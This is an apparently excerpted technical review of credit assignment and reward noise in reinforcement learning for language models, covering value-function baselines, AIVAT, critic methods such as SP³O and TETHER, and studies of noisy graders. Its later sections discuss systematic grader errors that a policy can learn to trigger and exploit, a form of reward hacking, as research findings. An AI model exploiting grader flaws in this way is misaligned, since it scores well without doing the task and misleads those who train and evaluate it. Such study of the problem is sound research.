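*The Credit Assignment Problem* discusses two proposals for agents whose experience is one continuous stream. The first is a search algorithm by Tobias Glasmachers and Jürgen Schmidhuber, which tries every policy a computer program could express. Over time it considers more policies, averages each over more trials, and makes each trial longer. Between trials, it uses the best policy found so far, and the share of time it spends doing so approaches 100%.

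The search uses longer trials instead of restarts. Each trial starts where the last one ended, but the effect of that starting point shrinks as the trial gets longer. This works only if the effects of the agent's earlier actions eventually fade, which is part of the ergodicity condition from the previous section. The search is also extremely slow. It tests each policy as a whole and learns nothing about one policy from another, so the requirements described above still apply.

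Schmidhuber's other proposal works even if the effects of earlier actions persist in the environment. The agent changes its policy, keeps the change for a while, then compares the average reward since the change with the average over its whole life. If the recent average is lower, the agent undoes the change. The policy determines when to make these comparisons, so the agent can learn how long a fair test takes. The method only requires good policies to get enough reward, consistently enough, to pass the comparison.

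Demski shows how comparing average rewards before and after a change fails when rewards steadily decline. Suppose the agent's original policy earns $10 - t$ at step $t$, and this decline of 1 per step continues whatever the agent does. After step 100, the agent finds a change that adds 20 to every reward. It averages −75.5 over the next ten steps, which is lower than its average of −40.5 over the first 100, so it undoes the change, even though the old policy would have averaged −95.5 over the same ten steps.

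To survive a ten-step test at that point, a change would have to add more than 55 per step. After 1,000 steps, it would have to add more than 505. Eventually no realistic improvement is large enough, and the agent stops learning. If rewards steadily rise, the agent makes the opposite error and keeps changes that make it worse.

In this example the agent could solve the problem by switching back and forth between the old and new policies. The old policy averages −85.5 over the ten steps before the change and would average −105.5 if the agent returned to it for ten steps after testing the new one. The new policy averages −75.5, which is 20 higher than the midpoint of those two averages, −95.5. But this works only if the decline is steady and the effects of one policy don't linger into the next test.

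The alternative is to predict the decline. Demski notes that AIXI, an idealised agent that considers every computable model of its environment, would handle this case. It could learn that rewards fall by 1 at each step and judge the change against what it would otherwise have earned.

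## Can a learned prediction of the return replace repeated trials?

A value function is much simpler than AIXI because it predicts only the expected return from the current situation. If that prediction is accurate, the learner can use it as the baseline for judging a single trial, instead of making eight or sixteen attempts at the same task to get one.

### How a value function pools trials

After each trial, the learner compares the predictions made along the way with the return that followed. It then adjusts the value function's weights to reduce the squared error:

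$$\sum_t \big(V(h_t) - R\big)^2$$

Here $h_t$ is everything that had happened by step $t$, and $R$ is the return. If the only reward comes at the end, every step of the trial has the same target.

A single return is a poor target for a learned prediction, but the prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average return, so luck averages out over many trials.

Suppose the agent attempts 1,000 different bugs once each and fixes 300. A value function that can't distinguish between the bugs will learn to predict 0.3 for all of them. Now suppose 400 of the bugs are typos, of which the agent fixes 60%, and 600 are timing errors, of which it fixes 10%. If the value function learns to distinguish the two types, its predictions move towards 0.6 and 0.1. Each prediction is then based on hundreds of trials, even though the agent never attempted any bug twice. The standard errors are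 about 2.4 and 1.2 percentage points. By comparison, the average of seven other attempts at a task that the agent solves half the time has a standard error of 19 points.

So a value function also averages repeated trials, but over similar situations instead of identical ones. Its prediction can be wrong when situations look similar but aren't. If one of the typos comes with a misleading bug report and the agent fixes it only 5% of the time, the value function may still predict 0.6. Eight attempts at that bug would probably all fail, which would expose the error.

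Researchers measure a value function by its explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that its predictions account for. In this example, the returns have a variance of 0.21. Subtracting the predicted return, 0.6 or 0.1 depending on the type of bug, leaves a variance of 0.15, so the predictions explain about 29% of the variance and the rest is luck within each type of bug.

### When a baseline leaves the update unbiased

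A baseline $b$ adds the term $-b\,\nabla \log \pi(a \mid s)$ to the REINFORCE update. If $b$ doesn't depend on which action the policy picks, this term averages to zero:

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, b\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

The proof doesn't require $b$ to be accurate, which is why a poor value function adds noise but no bias.

The baseline can also use information the policy doesn't have. Venkatraman and colleagues point out that it may depend on a reference answer or on other attempts at the same task, since the agent's next token affects neither. It must not depend on the trial's own later tokens, feedback or reward. In the extreme case, a baseline equal to the trial's own return would make every advantage zero, and the agent would learn nothing. Their software therefore computes each trial's advantages before the value function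 trains on that trial.

In the two-action example from earlier, a baseline of 0.55 cut the number of updates needed from 876 to 392. The policy picks each action half the time, and A pays 50% of the time and B 60%, so B's score changes like this:

| What happens | Probability | Change without a baseline | Change with a baseline of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B pays | 0.30 | +0.5 | +0.225 |
| B doesn't pay | 0.20 | 0 | −0.275 |
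| A pays | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.225 |
| A doesn't pay | 0.25 | 0 | +0.275 |

The average change is 0.025 in both columns, but the variance falls from 0.137 to 0.061. For any fixed baseline $b$, the number of updates needed is

$$392 + 1600\,(b - 0.55)^2$$

A value function that is wrong by 0.1 requires only 16 extra updates. One that is wrong by 0.19 requires about 57, roughly as many as using the average of seven other trials. In this example, then, a value function can replace a group of eight if its typical error is below 0.19. Any baseline between 0 and 1.1 is better than none.

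Learning still takes 392 updates with a perfect prediction of the average return, because the average isn't enough to tell whether a particular payoff was lucky. Removing more of the noise requires estimating how much of each payoff was luck.

### Baselines that estimate the luck

*Quantile Credit Assignment* by Mesnard and colleagues, the source of the example about driving home in the snow, measures luck as a quantile. A network learns the whole distribution of returns for each action. After a trial, the method finds where the return falls in the distribution for the chosen action, say at the worst 5%. The baseline is the average over all actions of the return at that same level of luck:

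$$b = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, Q(s, a, \hat\tau)$$

where $\hat\tau$ is the estimated quantile and $Q(s,a,\hat\tau)$ is the return of action $a$ at that quantile.

Suppose the driver picks each route equally often, and the usual route averages 30 minutes and the new one 25. On the snowiest 5% of days, they take 50 and 45 minutes. A snowy 45-minute trip on the new route is 17.5 minutes worse than the overall average of 27.5 minutes, but 2.5 minutes better than the equal-luck baseline of 47.5 minutes. The 2.5 minutes is the right credit, because the new route saves 5 minutes over the usual one and the baseline is halfway between them.

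In the example with two actions that give a reward of 0 or 1, exact distributions would cut the number of updates from 392 to about 36. (Each return here matches a range of quantiles, so the method would have to draw one at random from that range.) But a learner with exact distributions could choose B, which gives a reward of 1 more often, without any of those updates. The method therefore helps only if the network can learn the distributions from other situations, or learn them faster than the policy learns from noisy returns.

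This baseline also has a weaker guarantee than an ordinary value function. Mesnard and colleagues prove that it leaves the update unbiased if the distributions are exact. If the distributions are wrong, the estimated luck can depend on which action the agent chose, and the proof above no longer applies.

They tested the method in a grid world with three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, collects ten apples in the second, and opens a door in the third if it has the key. Opening the door gives a reward of 1. Each apple gives a random reward between −8 and 8.2, so the ten apples together add noise with a standard deviation of about 15. In the median of 20 runs, a policy gradient with an ordinary value function never learned to fetch the key. A learner that predicted the whole distribution of returns but used only its average as the baseline made some progress, and the equal-luck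 baseline did much better.

The return doesn't always show how much of a reward was luck. In another task, the agent chose between two coloured squares, received a reward with random noise added, and then saw a colour that revealed the size of the noise. The basic method did only slightly better than guessing. A version that also used later observations to estimate the noise chose correctly nearly every time.

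Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, ask instead whether the agent would still have received a given reward after a different action. Their method, COCOA (counterfactual contribution analysis), trains a "hindsight" model to guess which action the agent took from the situation and a reward that came later. The contribution of action $a$ to reward $u$ is

$$w(s,a,u) = \frac{P(a \mid s, u)}{\pi(a \mid s)} - 1$$

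Suppose the agent picks up the key half the time. It can only get the door's reward if it picked up the key, so the contribution is 1/0.5 − 1 = 1 for picking it up and 0/0.5 − 1 = −1 for leaving it. Getting an apple's reward doesn't change the probability that the agent picked up the key, so the contribution is 0.5/0.5 − 1 = 0 and the apple's reward doesn't affect the update for the key. A value function, by contrast, would have to predict the total reward from the apples and the door.

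In a simplified version of the key task, COCOA kept working as the distance between key and door increased, while the comparison methods got worse. Its updates can be biased if the hindsight model is wrong. It also struggled when an apple gave exactly the same reward as the door, because the size of the reward no longer identified its source. A variant that learned to recognize the rewarding object didn't have this problem.

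COCOA applies its contributions only to later rewards and treats the reward at the current step as REINFORCE does. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026) show in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* that this can make COCOA very noisy. In their test, only the first of 50 actions matters, and every step but the last gives a random reward. COCOA learned slowly even with a perfect hindsight model. Their successor to COCOA, R-HCA, also weights the current reward by hindsight.

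In a single choice between actions with average rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 and a standard deviation of 5, COCOA's updates had a variance of 5.99 and R-HCA's had a variance of 0.11. That comparison used a perfect hindsight model, which again assumes the learner already knows what it is trying to find out. The 50-step task is better evidence, because R-HCA learned fastest there even when it had to learn its hindsight model along the way.

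Ordinary value functions did better on other tasks. Ramesh and colleagues built a game of catch in which the paddle stopped responding after a set number of steps and random rewards arrived until the end. R-HCA performed best when the paddle froze early and the noise was high. With low noise, a standard method with a value function was best at nearly every setting. The standard method also learned slightly faster at balancing a pole and did much better at landing a simulated spacecraft, where useful feedback comes soon after each action.

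### Removing card luck from poker results

Learned predictions can also reduce the number of repeats needed to test a finished policy. In 2015 a poker program called Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days. It lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets), which professionals consider a huge margin. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) notes that even this result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

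AIVAT uses a value function to subtract luck from each hand. For every card dealt, it adds a correction to the player's winnings:

$$\text{correction} = \mathbb{E}_a[u(a)] - u(o)$$

Here $u(o)$ is the estimated value of the player's position after the actual card is dealt, and $\mathbb{E}_a[u(a)]$ is the average of that estimate over all the cards that could have been dealt. If the average was 1 chip and the actual card raised the estimate to 6, AIVAT subtracts 5 from the result. The correction averages to zero even if the estimates are poor, because the probability of each card is known exactly.

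If the tester knows a player's strategy, AIVAT can correct for that player's random choices in the same way. It also averages over the private cards the player could have held, since the opponent can't see them and would have acted the same whichever cards they were.

Burch and colleagues tested this on a million hands between two copies of a program playing two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. They knew the strategy of one of them:

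| Method | Standard deviation per hand, in chips | Hands needed, relative to raw results |
|---|---|---|
| Raw results | 26.0 | 100% |
| Correcting for the cards | 21.3 | 67% |
| Also averaging over possible private cards | 16.1 | 38% |
| AIVAT | 8.1 | 10% |

The reduction was almost the same against a much stronger opponent. More accurate value functions give larger reductions. In a tiny version of poker where the value function was nearly exact, AIVAT cut the standard deviation by 99.8%.

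The poker program Pluribus played 10,000 hands at a six-player table with five professionals. In the raw results, it lost an average of 70 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 88. With AIVAT, the estimate became a win of 48 thousandths per hand, with a standard error of 25. Reaching that precision from raw results would have taken about twelve times as many hands.

Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, used the same hands to show how the method can go wrong. They fitted a value function to the hands it was supposed to correct, choosing it to make the results look as consistent as possible. All 14 players then appeared to win more than 2,000 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. They could also make any chosen player look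 like a certain winner or a certain loser. The proof that AIVAT is unbiased assumes a value function that doesn't depend on the luck in the hands under test, so testers have to fix it before they see the results. (Kim and Sandholm stress that the original Pluribus analysis was sound.)

A badly trained value function can also increase the noise. Kim and Sandholm trained one on 1,000 hands at a time and tested it on other hands. Without access to Pluribus's strategy, they could correct only for luck in the cards. The standard error rose from 88 to 99, then fell to 75 when they gave less weight to hands where the value function was uncertain. For the same precision, the weighted version takes 43% fewer hands than the unweighted version, but only about 27% fewer than using the raw results. The weighting can also introduce a small bias.

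AIVAT is the clearest case of a learned prediction replacing repeated trials, and it replaces about nine in ten of them. But it depends on knowing the odds of every card, and nobody knows the equivalent odds for a coding agent, such as the chance that a download will time out.

### Where value functions fail in training

A value function's predictions have to change as the policy changes. Suppose training raises the agent's success rate on a task from 30% to 60% while the value function still predicts 0.3. The average squared advantage is then 0.33 instead of the 0.24 that an accurate prediction would give. So the updates get noisier when the policy is improving fastest.

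In *V0.5*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) also argue that value functions make systematic errors on unfamiliar tasks. This is plausible, since pooling works only if the network has been trained on something similar, but they don't measure the size of these errors.

A group average also fails to separate good steps from bad ones within a trial, because it is the same for every step, while a value function can change as the trial goes on. In the first section's example, the prediction for a coding agent went from 0.3 to 0.55 and then down to 0.1. If the patch then fails, a group average of 0.3 gives every step an advantage of −0.3. A learner that relies on its value function can instead use the changes in the prediction, which credit the first step with +0.25 and the second with −0.45. Most implementations use a parameter $\lambda$ to choose between the two approaches. At $\lambda = 1$, each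 step's advantage is the actual return minus the prediction, and at $\lambda = 0$ it is the change in the prediction.

This finer credit is possible only if the predictions change when the agent's prospects change. In *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that the predictions often miss these changes. PPO is a widely used algorithm that trains a value function (a "critic") alongside the policy. They paused a language model at 19 points in each of 64 answers and ran at least 128 continuations from each point to measure the true chance of success. That chance often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points, while the critic's prediction stayed almost flat and sometimes moved the wrong way. They call this value flattening.

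They suggest two causes. The first is that every token in an answer has the same target, so the training error splits into two parts:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - R)^2 = (\bar v - R)^2 + \frac{1}{T}\sum_t (v_t - \bar v)^2$$

The second part penalizes any variation in the predictions $v_t$ around their average $\bar v$. For the failed patch, the correct predictions of 0.3, 0.55 and 0.1 have an average squared error of 0.134, while a constant prediction of 0.317 has an error of only 0.100. Over unlimited trials, the correct predictions would still have the smallest error, so this penalty can explain flattening only when the critic has limited data or training.

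The second cause is that neighbouring points in an answer share nearly all of their text, so their updates push the critic's weights in nearly the same direction. Thousands of these updates make the critic's predictions more alike. Li and colleagues also saw flattening in FrozenLake, the slippery grid game described earlier, and it got worse as they enlarged the grid without changing the training.

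Their remedy, SP³O, trains the critic at only three points in each answer, 30%, 60% and 90% of the way through, with a fourth near the end of long answers. This reduced the critic's error at those three points by 36%, 11% and 21%. The policies improved too. The table gives average test scores in percent for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on mathematics problems:

| Model and tests | PPO | GRPO | SP³O |
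|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, mathematics | 37.6 | 39.3 | 45.6 |
| 8 billion, mathematics | 48.5 | 47.9 | 50.5 |
| 4 billion, other reasoning | 52.0 | 56.4 | 59.3 |
| 8 billion, other reasoning | 64.4 | 64.9 | 66.4 |

Using the ordinary critic gave worse results than using group averages in three of the four comparisons, but using the critic trained at a few points gave better results in all four. The choice of points matters as well as their number. With three random points per answer, the smaller model scored 36.6 in mathematics, slightly below its score with ordinary PPO.

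### Critics against group averages

VinePPO, a method from 2024, avoided the critic's errors by not training a critic. It estimated the value of intermediate points by running extra continuations from each one, as Li and colleagues did for their measurements. This gives detailed credit without a learned prediction, but the computation required grows with the length of the answer and the number of points.

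*Le Critique* (Venkatraman and colleagues, August 2026) compares critics with group averages directly. All the runs in the main comparison started from the same 4-billion-parameter language model and used $\lambda = 1$, so the critic could help only by reducing noise. The tasks were Reasoning Gym (a mixture of reasoning puzzles), CodeIO (predicting the inputs or outputs of programs), and filling in a Sudoku one cell at a time.

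They also tested "privileged value functions", their term for critics given extra information. The critic received the correct answer in Reasoning Gym, the completed grid in Sudoku, and the other three attempts at the same problem, with their rewards, in CodeIO. The policy never had this information, but the rule above allows a baseline to use it.

| Task | Attempts per group | Runs per method | Ordinary critic against group average | Privileged critic against group average |
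|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning Gym | 8 | 2 | Better | Better |
| CodeIO | 4 | 3 | Slightly worse | Better |
| Sudoku | 4 | 3 | Worse | Better |

Giving the critic the solved Sudoku grid helped most. That critic only has to compare a half-filled grid with the solution, whereas an ordinary critic practically has to solve the puzzle to evaluate the grid. The privileged critics also explained more of the variance in returns than ordinary critics did on every task.

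In a further experiment on Reasoning Gym, the agent attempted each puzzle only once per batch, so there was no group of attempts to average. The policy still learned with either critic, and with the privileged critic it kept improving past the point where progress with the ordinary critic levelled off. So a learned prediction can replace repeated attempts, at least on these puzzles.

Two or three runs per method are too few to put much weight on the small differences. The comparison also gave each method the same number of trials but not the same computing power. In the group experiments, group averages used two to four machines, and the critics needed two more with eight processors each. Those two machines could have run more trials instead. Venkatraman and colleagues did not test whether larger groups would have changed the ranking, but they doubt it, because going from 8 to 16 attempts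 reduces the baseline's error only from 0.19 to 0.13 and halves the number of tasks in a batch.

Earlier comparisons may also have understated what critics can do. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.999888 instead of 1 clearly improved both kinds of critic on Reasoning Gym. At that setting, about 40% of the final reward still reaches the first token of an 8,192-token answer. At 0.95, a common choice in older work, less than 1% is left after 100 tokens. Some earlier comparisons that went against critics used values this low, so their results may be due more to the setting than to the critic itself.

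### Combining predictions with repeated trials

A learner can also use both repeated trials and a learned prediction, and rely on whichever is more accurate. V0.5, which builds on the value model V0, starts with a prediction from a model that stays fixed during training. This model estimates the policy's current ability from a list of 256 recent tasks and results, then predicts the policy's success rate on a new task. The list changes as the policy improves, so the model doesn't have to be retrained.

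The policy then attempts the task $k$ times, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure. Call the prediction $V$ and the average reward $\bar v$. The method first estimates how far the prediction is off, after allowing for luck in the trials:

$$\hat\Delta^2 = \max\left(0,\ (\bar v - V)^2 - \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

The $1/k$ is the largest variance that the average of $k$ such rewards can have. The weight on the trials and the resulting baseline are

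$$w = \frac{\hat\Delta^2}{\hat\Delta^2 + 1/k}, \qquad b = w\,\bar v + (1-w)\,V$$

Suppose one of four trials succeeds, so the average reward is −0.5.

- **With a prediction of 0 (a 50% success rate),** the squared gap is 0.25, which is no more than luck could explain. The estimated error is 0, the trials get no weight and the baseline is 0.
- **With a prediction of 0.8 (a 90% success rate),** the squared gap is 1.69 and the estimated error is 1.44. The trials get a weight of 1.44/1.69, or about 85%, and the prediction gets the other 15%. The baseline is about −0.31.

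Disagreement also makes the method add trials, two at a time, until there are roughly $16 - 1/\hat\Delta^2$. It stops at four in the first case and would continue to about 15 in the second if the disagreement persisted.

With four trials, a correct prediction of 50% loses most of its weight only if all four succeed or all four fail, which happens one time in eight. With two trials, it would lose half its weight half the time. This fits the experiments, in which training with one or two trials per task failed to converge.

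Zhang and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems and tested it on six sets of competition and textbook questions. V0.5 learned faster than GRPO and DAPO did with 16 trials per task, and the researchers report a final improvement of more than 10%. Even without the extra trials, V0.5 with fixed groups of four or eight trials per task beat GRPO with 16 when the total number of trials per update was the same.

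Three things make this result less general than it looks:

- The prediction model learned from records of earlier training runs, each with more than 200 saved versions of a policy and about 20,000 trials per version. That is over four million trials per run. The savings come afterwards, if developers can reuse the model often enough.
- Those records included runs of the same language model that the experiment then trained, so the experiment doesn't test predictions for an unfamiliar one.
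- The baseline depends on the trial's own reward in a way that a change of step size can't undo, so the updates are slightly biased. Zhang and colleagues accept this in exchange for less noise.

TETHER, the other method in *Le Critique*, avoids that bias. It mixes an ordinary critic's prediction $V$ with the average reward of the other trials in the group, $b^{\text{LOO}}$:

$$b = (1-\rho)\,b^{\text{LOO}} + \rho\,V$$

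All tasks share a single weight $\rho$. It starts at 0, so early training relies entirely on the group. After each batch, the learner computes the weight that would have best predicted that batch's returns and moves $\rho$ 5% of the way towards it. The new weight is used only from the next batch, so no trial's baseline depends on its own return.

A weighted average of the critic's prediction and the results of repeated trials can be more accurate than either alone. With groups of four trials on a task that the agent solves half the time, the average of the other three trials has a typical error of 0.29. If the critic's typical error is 0.20 and the two errors are independent, the best weight on the critic is about 0.68, which reduces the typical error to 0.16.

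Venkatraman and colleagues tested TETHER on the three earlier tasks and on MiniF2F, a set of mathematical theorems to prove in Lean. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four. It beat group averages on Reasoning Gym and MiniF2F, tied with them on CodeIO and lost to them on Sudoku, though by less than the ordinary critic did.

$\rho$ also rose highest on Sudoku, so the critic eventually predicted returns well on the task where relying on it alone had done worst. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that a poorly trained critic slows the policy's first improvements and that this early delay compounds. If so, repeated trials are most useful at the start of training, before the critic has enough experience to pool.

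## Do a grader's mistakes average out?

A group average and a critic both estimate the reward the grader gives, including its mistakes. Random mistakes mostly cancel out over many updates, like other kinds of luck, but mistakes the policy can learn to cause do not.

### Random errors shrink the signal

Suppose the grader rewards a wrong output with probability $f_+$ (the false-positive rate) and withholds the reward from a right one with probability $f_-$ (the false-negative rate). Suppose also that these rates are the same for all wrong outputs and for all right ones. If $r^*$ is the intended reward, 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is a straight-line function of it:

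$$\mathbb{E}[r \mid r^*] = f_+ + J\,r^*, \qquad J = 1 - f_+ - f_-$$

A wrong output receives an average reward of $f_+$ and a right one receives $1 - f_-$, so the slope is $J = 1 - f_- - f_+$, which statisticians call Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one that rewards right and wrong outputs equally often, and −1 for one that is always wrong.

A policy with a true success rate of $p$ earns $f_+ + Jp$ on average. Subtracting this baseline removes $f_+$:

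$$\text{average advantage} = J\,(r^* - p)$$

Random errors therefore multiply every average advantage by $J$. Learning slows when $J$ is between 0 and 1, stalls at 0 and reverses below 0. Gupta and Joshi note that the factor is exactly $J$ if the learner only subtracts the average reward, but GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which adds another factor.

For example, a grader with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives has a $J$ of 0.7. A policy with a true success rate of 30% would score 31%, so the grader would seem accurate. But an improvement from 30% to 33% would raise the score by only 2.1 points, and detecting it would take about 7,750 trials of each policy, instead of 3,760 with a perfect grader.

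### When most rewarded outputs are wrong

Now suppose only 1% of a policy's outputs are right, and the grader has 2% false positives and no false negatives. Out of 10,000 outputs, it rewards all 100 right ones and 198 of the 9,900 wrong ones. Two-thirds of the rewarded outputs are wrong, yet $J$ is 0.98. With the average reward of 0.0298 as the baseline, the advantages add up like this:

| Outputs | Number | Advantage of each | Total |
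|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 100 | +0.970 | +97 |
| Wrong but rewarded | 198 | +0.970 | +192 |
| Wrong and not rewarded | 9,702 | −0.030 | −289 |

The wrong outputs get a total of −97, because the small penalties on 9,702 of them outweigh the rewards for the other 198. The right outputs get +97, compared with +99 under a perfect grader. The learner can improve without any information about which of the 298 successes were real.

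The false successes still make each update noisier. The average squared advantage rises from 0.0099 to 0.0289. If every output moves the weights by a similar amount, the learner therefore needs roughly three times as many trials to average out the noise equally well. Methods that give rare successes extra weight, such as MaxRL, make this noise worse.

The result also depends on false positives being spread evenly over all wrong outputs, so that any particular wrong answer earns a reward only one time in fifty. If the grader always accepted one type of wrong answer, that type would get the same advantage as a right answer.

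### Does noise change the speed or the outcome?

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how random errors affect GRPO over a whole training run. They treat each question as a choice between right and wrong ways of answering it. In the simplest case, the success rate $p$ changes at a speed of

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards the grader gives. Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines whether $p$ moves towards 100% or towards zero. As long as $J$ is positive, noise changes only the speed. By their estimate, a $J$ of 0.5 means about twice as many updates.

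To test this, they trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped the verdicts of the unit tests at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of new problems on the first attempt. Each row shows the average of five runs with 1,410 updates:

| $J$ | False positives | False negatives | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
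| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The model improved when $J$ was positive, barely changed when it was zero, and lost nearly all its ability when it was slightly negative. The experiments were too short to show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one, so only the theory supports that part of the claim.

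The two rows with a $J$ of 0.3 show that false positives cost more than false negatives here. The factor $\sigma$ can explain this. At a success rate of 12.8%, a grader that misses 70% of right answers gives few rewards, so $\sigma$ is only 0.19 and $J/\sigma$ is 1.56. A grader that accepts 70% of wrong answers rewards about three-quarters of all outputs, which makes $\sigma$ 0.44 and $J/\sigma$ only 0.68. With perfect grading, $J/\sigma$ would be 2.99. By the same formula, the two kinds of error do equal harm at a success rate of 50%, and false negatives do more harm above it. (Rad and colleagues link the asymmetry to their results on long-run convergence, but those favour the grader with no false negatives.)

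*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) found a smaller difference in the same direction. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 48.4 on six test sets with clean rewards, 47.8 with 10% false negatives and 46.8 with 10% false positives.

Noise can also lower the final success rate, even when $J$ is positive. Many developers add a KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the penalty balances the reward. A lower $J$ weakens the reward's effect, so the policy stops improving earlier, however long training continues. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments by El Mansouri and others that used such a penalty and a fixed amount of training. Random flips lowered the success rate by 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points, depending on the model, although another unusual setting may explain part of the drop.

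### Evidence that models tolerate noise

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained the model Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems and flipped the reward for every answer to a random share of the questions. The model scored about 5% on the test set MATH-500 before training. Its best score was 75.9% with correct rewards and 72.0% with rewards flipped on 40% of the questions ($J = 0.2$). Training failed when they flipped the rewards on half the questions, as the theory predicts for a $J$ of zero.

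This tolerance looks less impressive in light of another of their experiments, in which they rewarded the model for using phrases such as "First I need to" and never checked its answers. The score still peaked at 70.2%, before the answers grew too long for the space allowed. So most of the rise from 5% didn't require a grader that could recognise right answers. Correct grading added only 5.6 points to the peak, and flipping the grades on 40% of the questions lost 3.8 of those points.

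The choice of model matters too. Lv and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B tolerated noise poorly, and Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed with 30% of questions flipped, even though $J$ was still 0.4. They also describe a study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards have a $J$ of zero, so they contain no information about which answers are right.

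Researchers disagree about the cause of that gain. Some suspect that the model had seen the test during its original training. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested noisy rewards on short Python problems. The reward was the share of a problem's three unit tests that a program passed. When they flipped the results of whole groups of trials, Qwen3 8B's score late in training stayed within one point of its score without noise at noise rates up to 20%, and within about two points at 30%. The validation set had only 90 problems, and at 20% noise the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

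They also compared different ways of making the errors. These are the best scores in each setting, mostly from one or two runs:

| Grading during training | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.900 | 0.905 |
| 10% of groups flipped | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| 10% of programs flipped | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| 10% of single test results flipped | 0.854 | 0.875 |
| Judge model with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 | not tested |
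| Judge model with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 | not tested |

All three kinds of flip have a $J$ of 0.8, but flipping whole groups did the least harm. Lv and colleagues had assumed the opposite, that flipping single answers would hardly matter. One likely reason group flips did less harm is that they can't create a difference between attempts that had the same result. If all eight attempts fail, a group flip rewards all eight and every advantage is still zero. If each result instead has an independent 10% chance of flipping, there is a 57% chance that at least one failure earns a reward.

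The results with the small judge model are a reason to be cautious about the paper's title. Qwen3 8B peaked early at 0.704 with this judge and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Plesner and colleagues also redrew their artificial noise each time a problem came up, so an error in one pass through the data might not recur in the next. They acknowledge that this doesn't test a grader that keeps making the same mistakes.

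### Evidence that noise is destructive

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied wrong answer keys. They started with mathematics problems that earlier researchers had paired with a model's own wrong answers. When they checked these problems, they discarded 16.4% of them, mainly because the supposedly wrong answers were right. They argue that these correct answers, used as keys, had made earlier results look too good.

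Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 8.5 to 10 points lower when trained on the remaining wrong keys than when trained on correct ones. On first attempts, the model trained on wrong keys did no better than one rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. Given several attempts at each problem, it did worse than the untrained model. Algorithms designed to cope with noisy data didn't help much when half the keys were wrong.

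Real errors were similarly harmful. Zhu and Kang checked 600 tasks that require writing a database query and found mistakes in 372. Models trained on the original tasks were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

If a key is wrong, a right answer never earns the reward, so the false-negative rate for that question is 100% and $J$ is $-f_+$. The false-positive rate $f_+$ is how often the model's wrong answers match the key. It is high here because the keys are mistakes the model already tends to make. During training, the model earned 149% more reward from the wrong keys than from the correct ones, and its answers became less varied.

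### How the two sides fit together

Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies concludes that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. It uses Egashira and colleagues' distinction between random and systematic errors:

- **Random errors** depend only on whether the output is right. They mostly slow learning.
- **Systematic errors** depend on something else about the output, such as its format or a particular word. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid them.

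On this account, the optimistic and pessimistic studies mostly tested different kinds of error. Flips that Lv and Plesner's teams chose at random tend to cancel out across questions, because the model uses the same weights for all of them. Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys reward habits the model already has, so errors on different questions can push the model in the same direction.

Some persistent errors do little harm. Gupta and Joshi cite a case where weak tests for basic Python problems inflated the training reward by 8.4 points without affecting accuracy on new problems. The false positives did not spread during 800 updates, so the policy apparently never learned to exploit them. Wrong answer keys do an intermediate amount of harm, because a policy can match the key to one question without learning a trick that works on every other question. The loss in Zhu and Kang's experiments grew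 steadily with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

The survey's explanation fits the evidence well, but the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested systematic errors directly. They trained two models to do sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can grade these perfectly, so the researchers could add one chosen error at a time and still measure true accuracy. The table shows how often each trained model answered new sums correctly on one attempt:

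| Error in the grader | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
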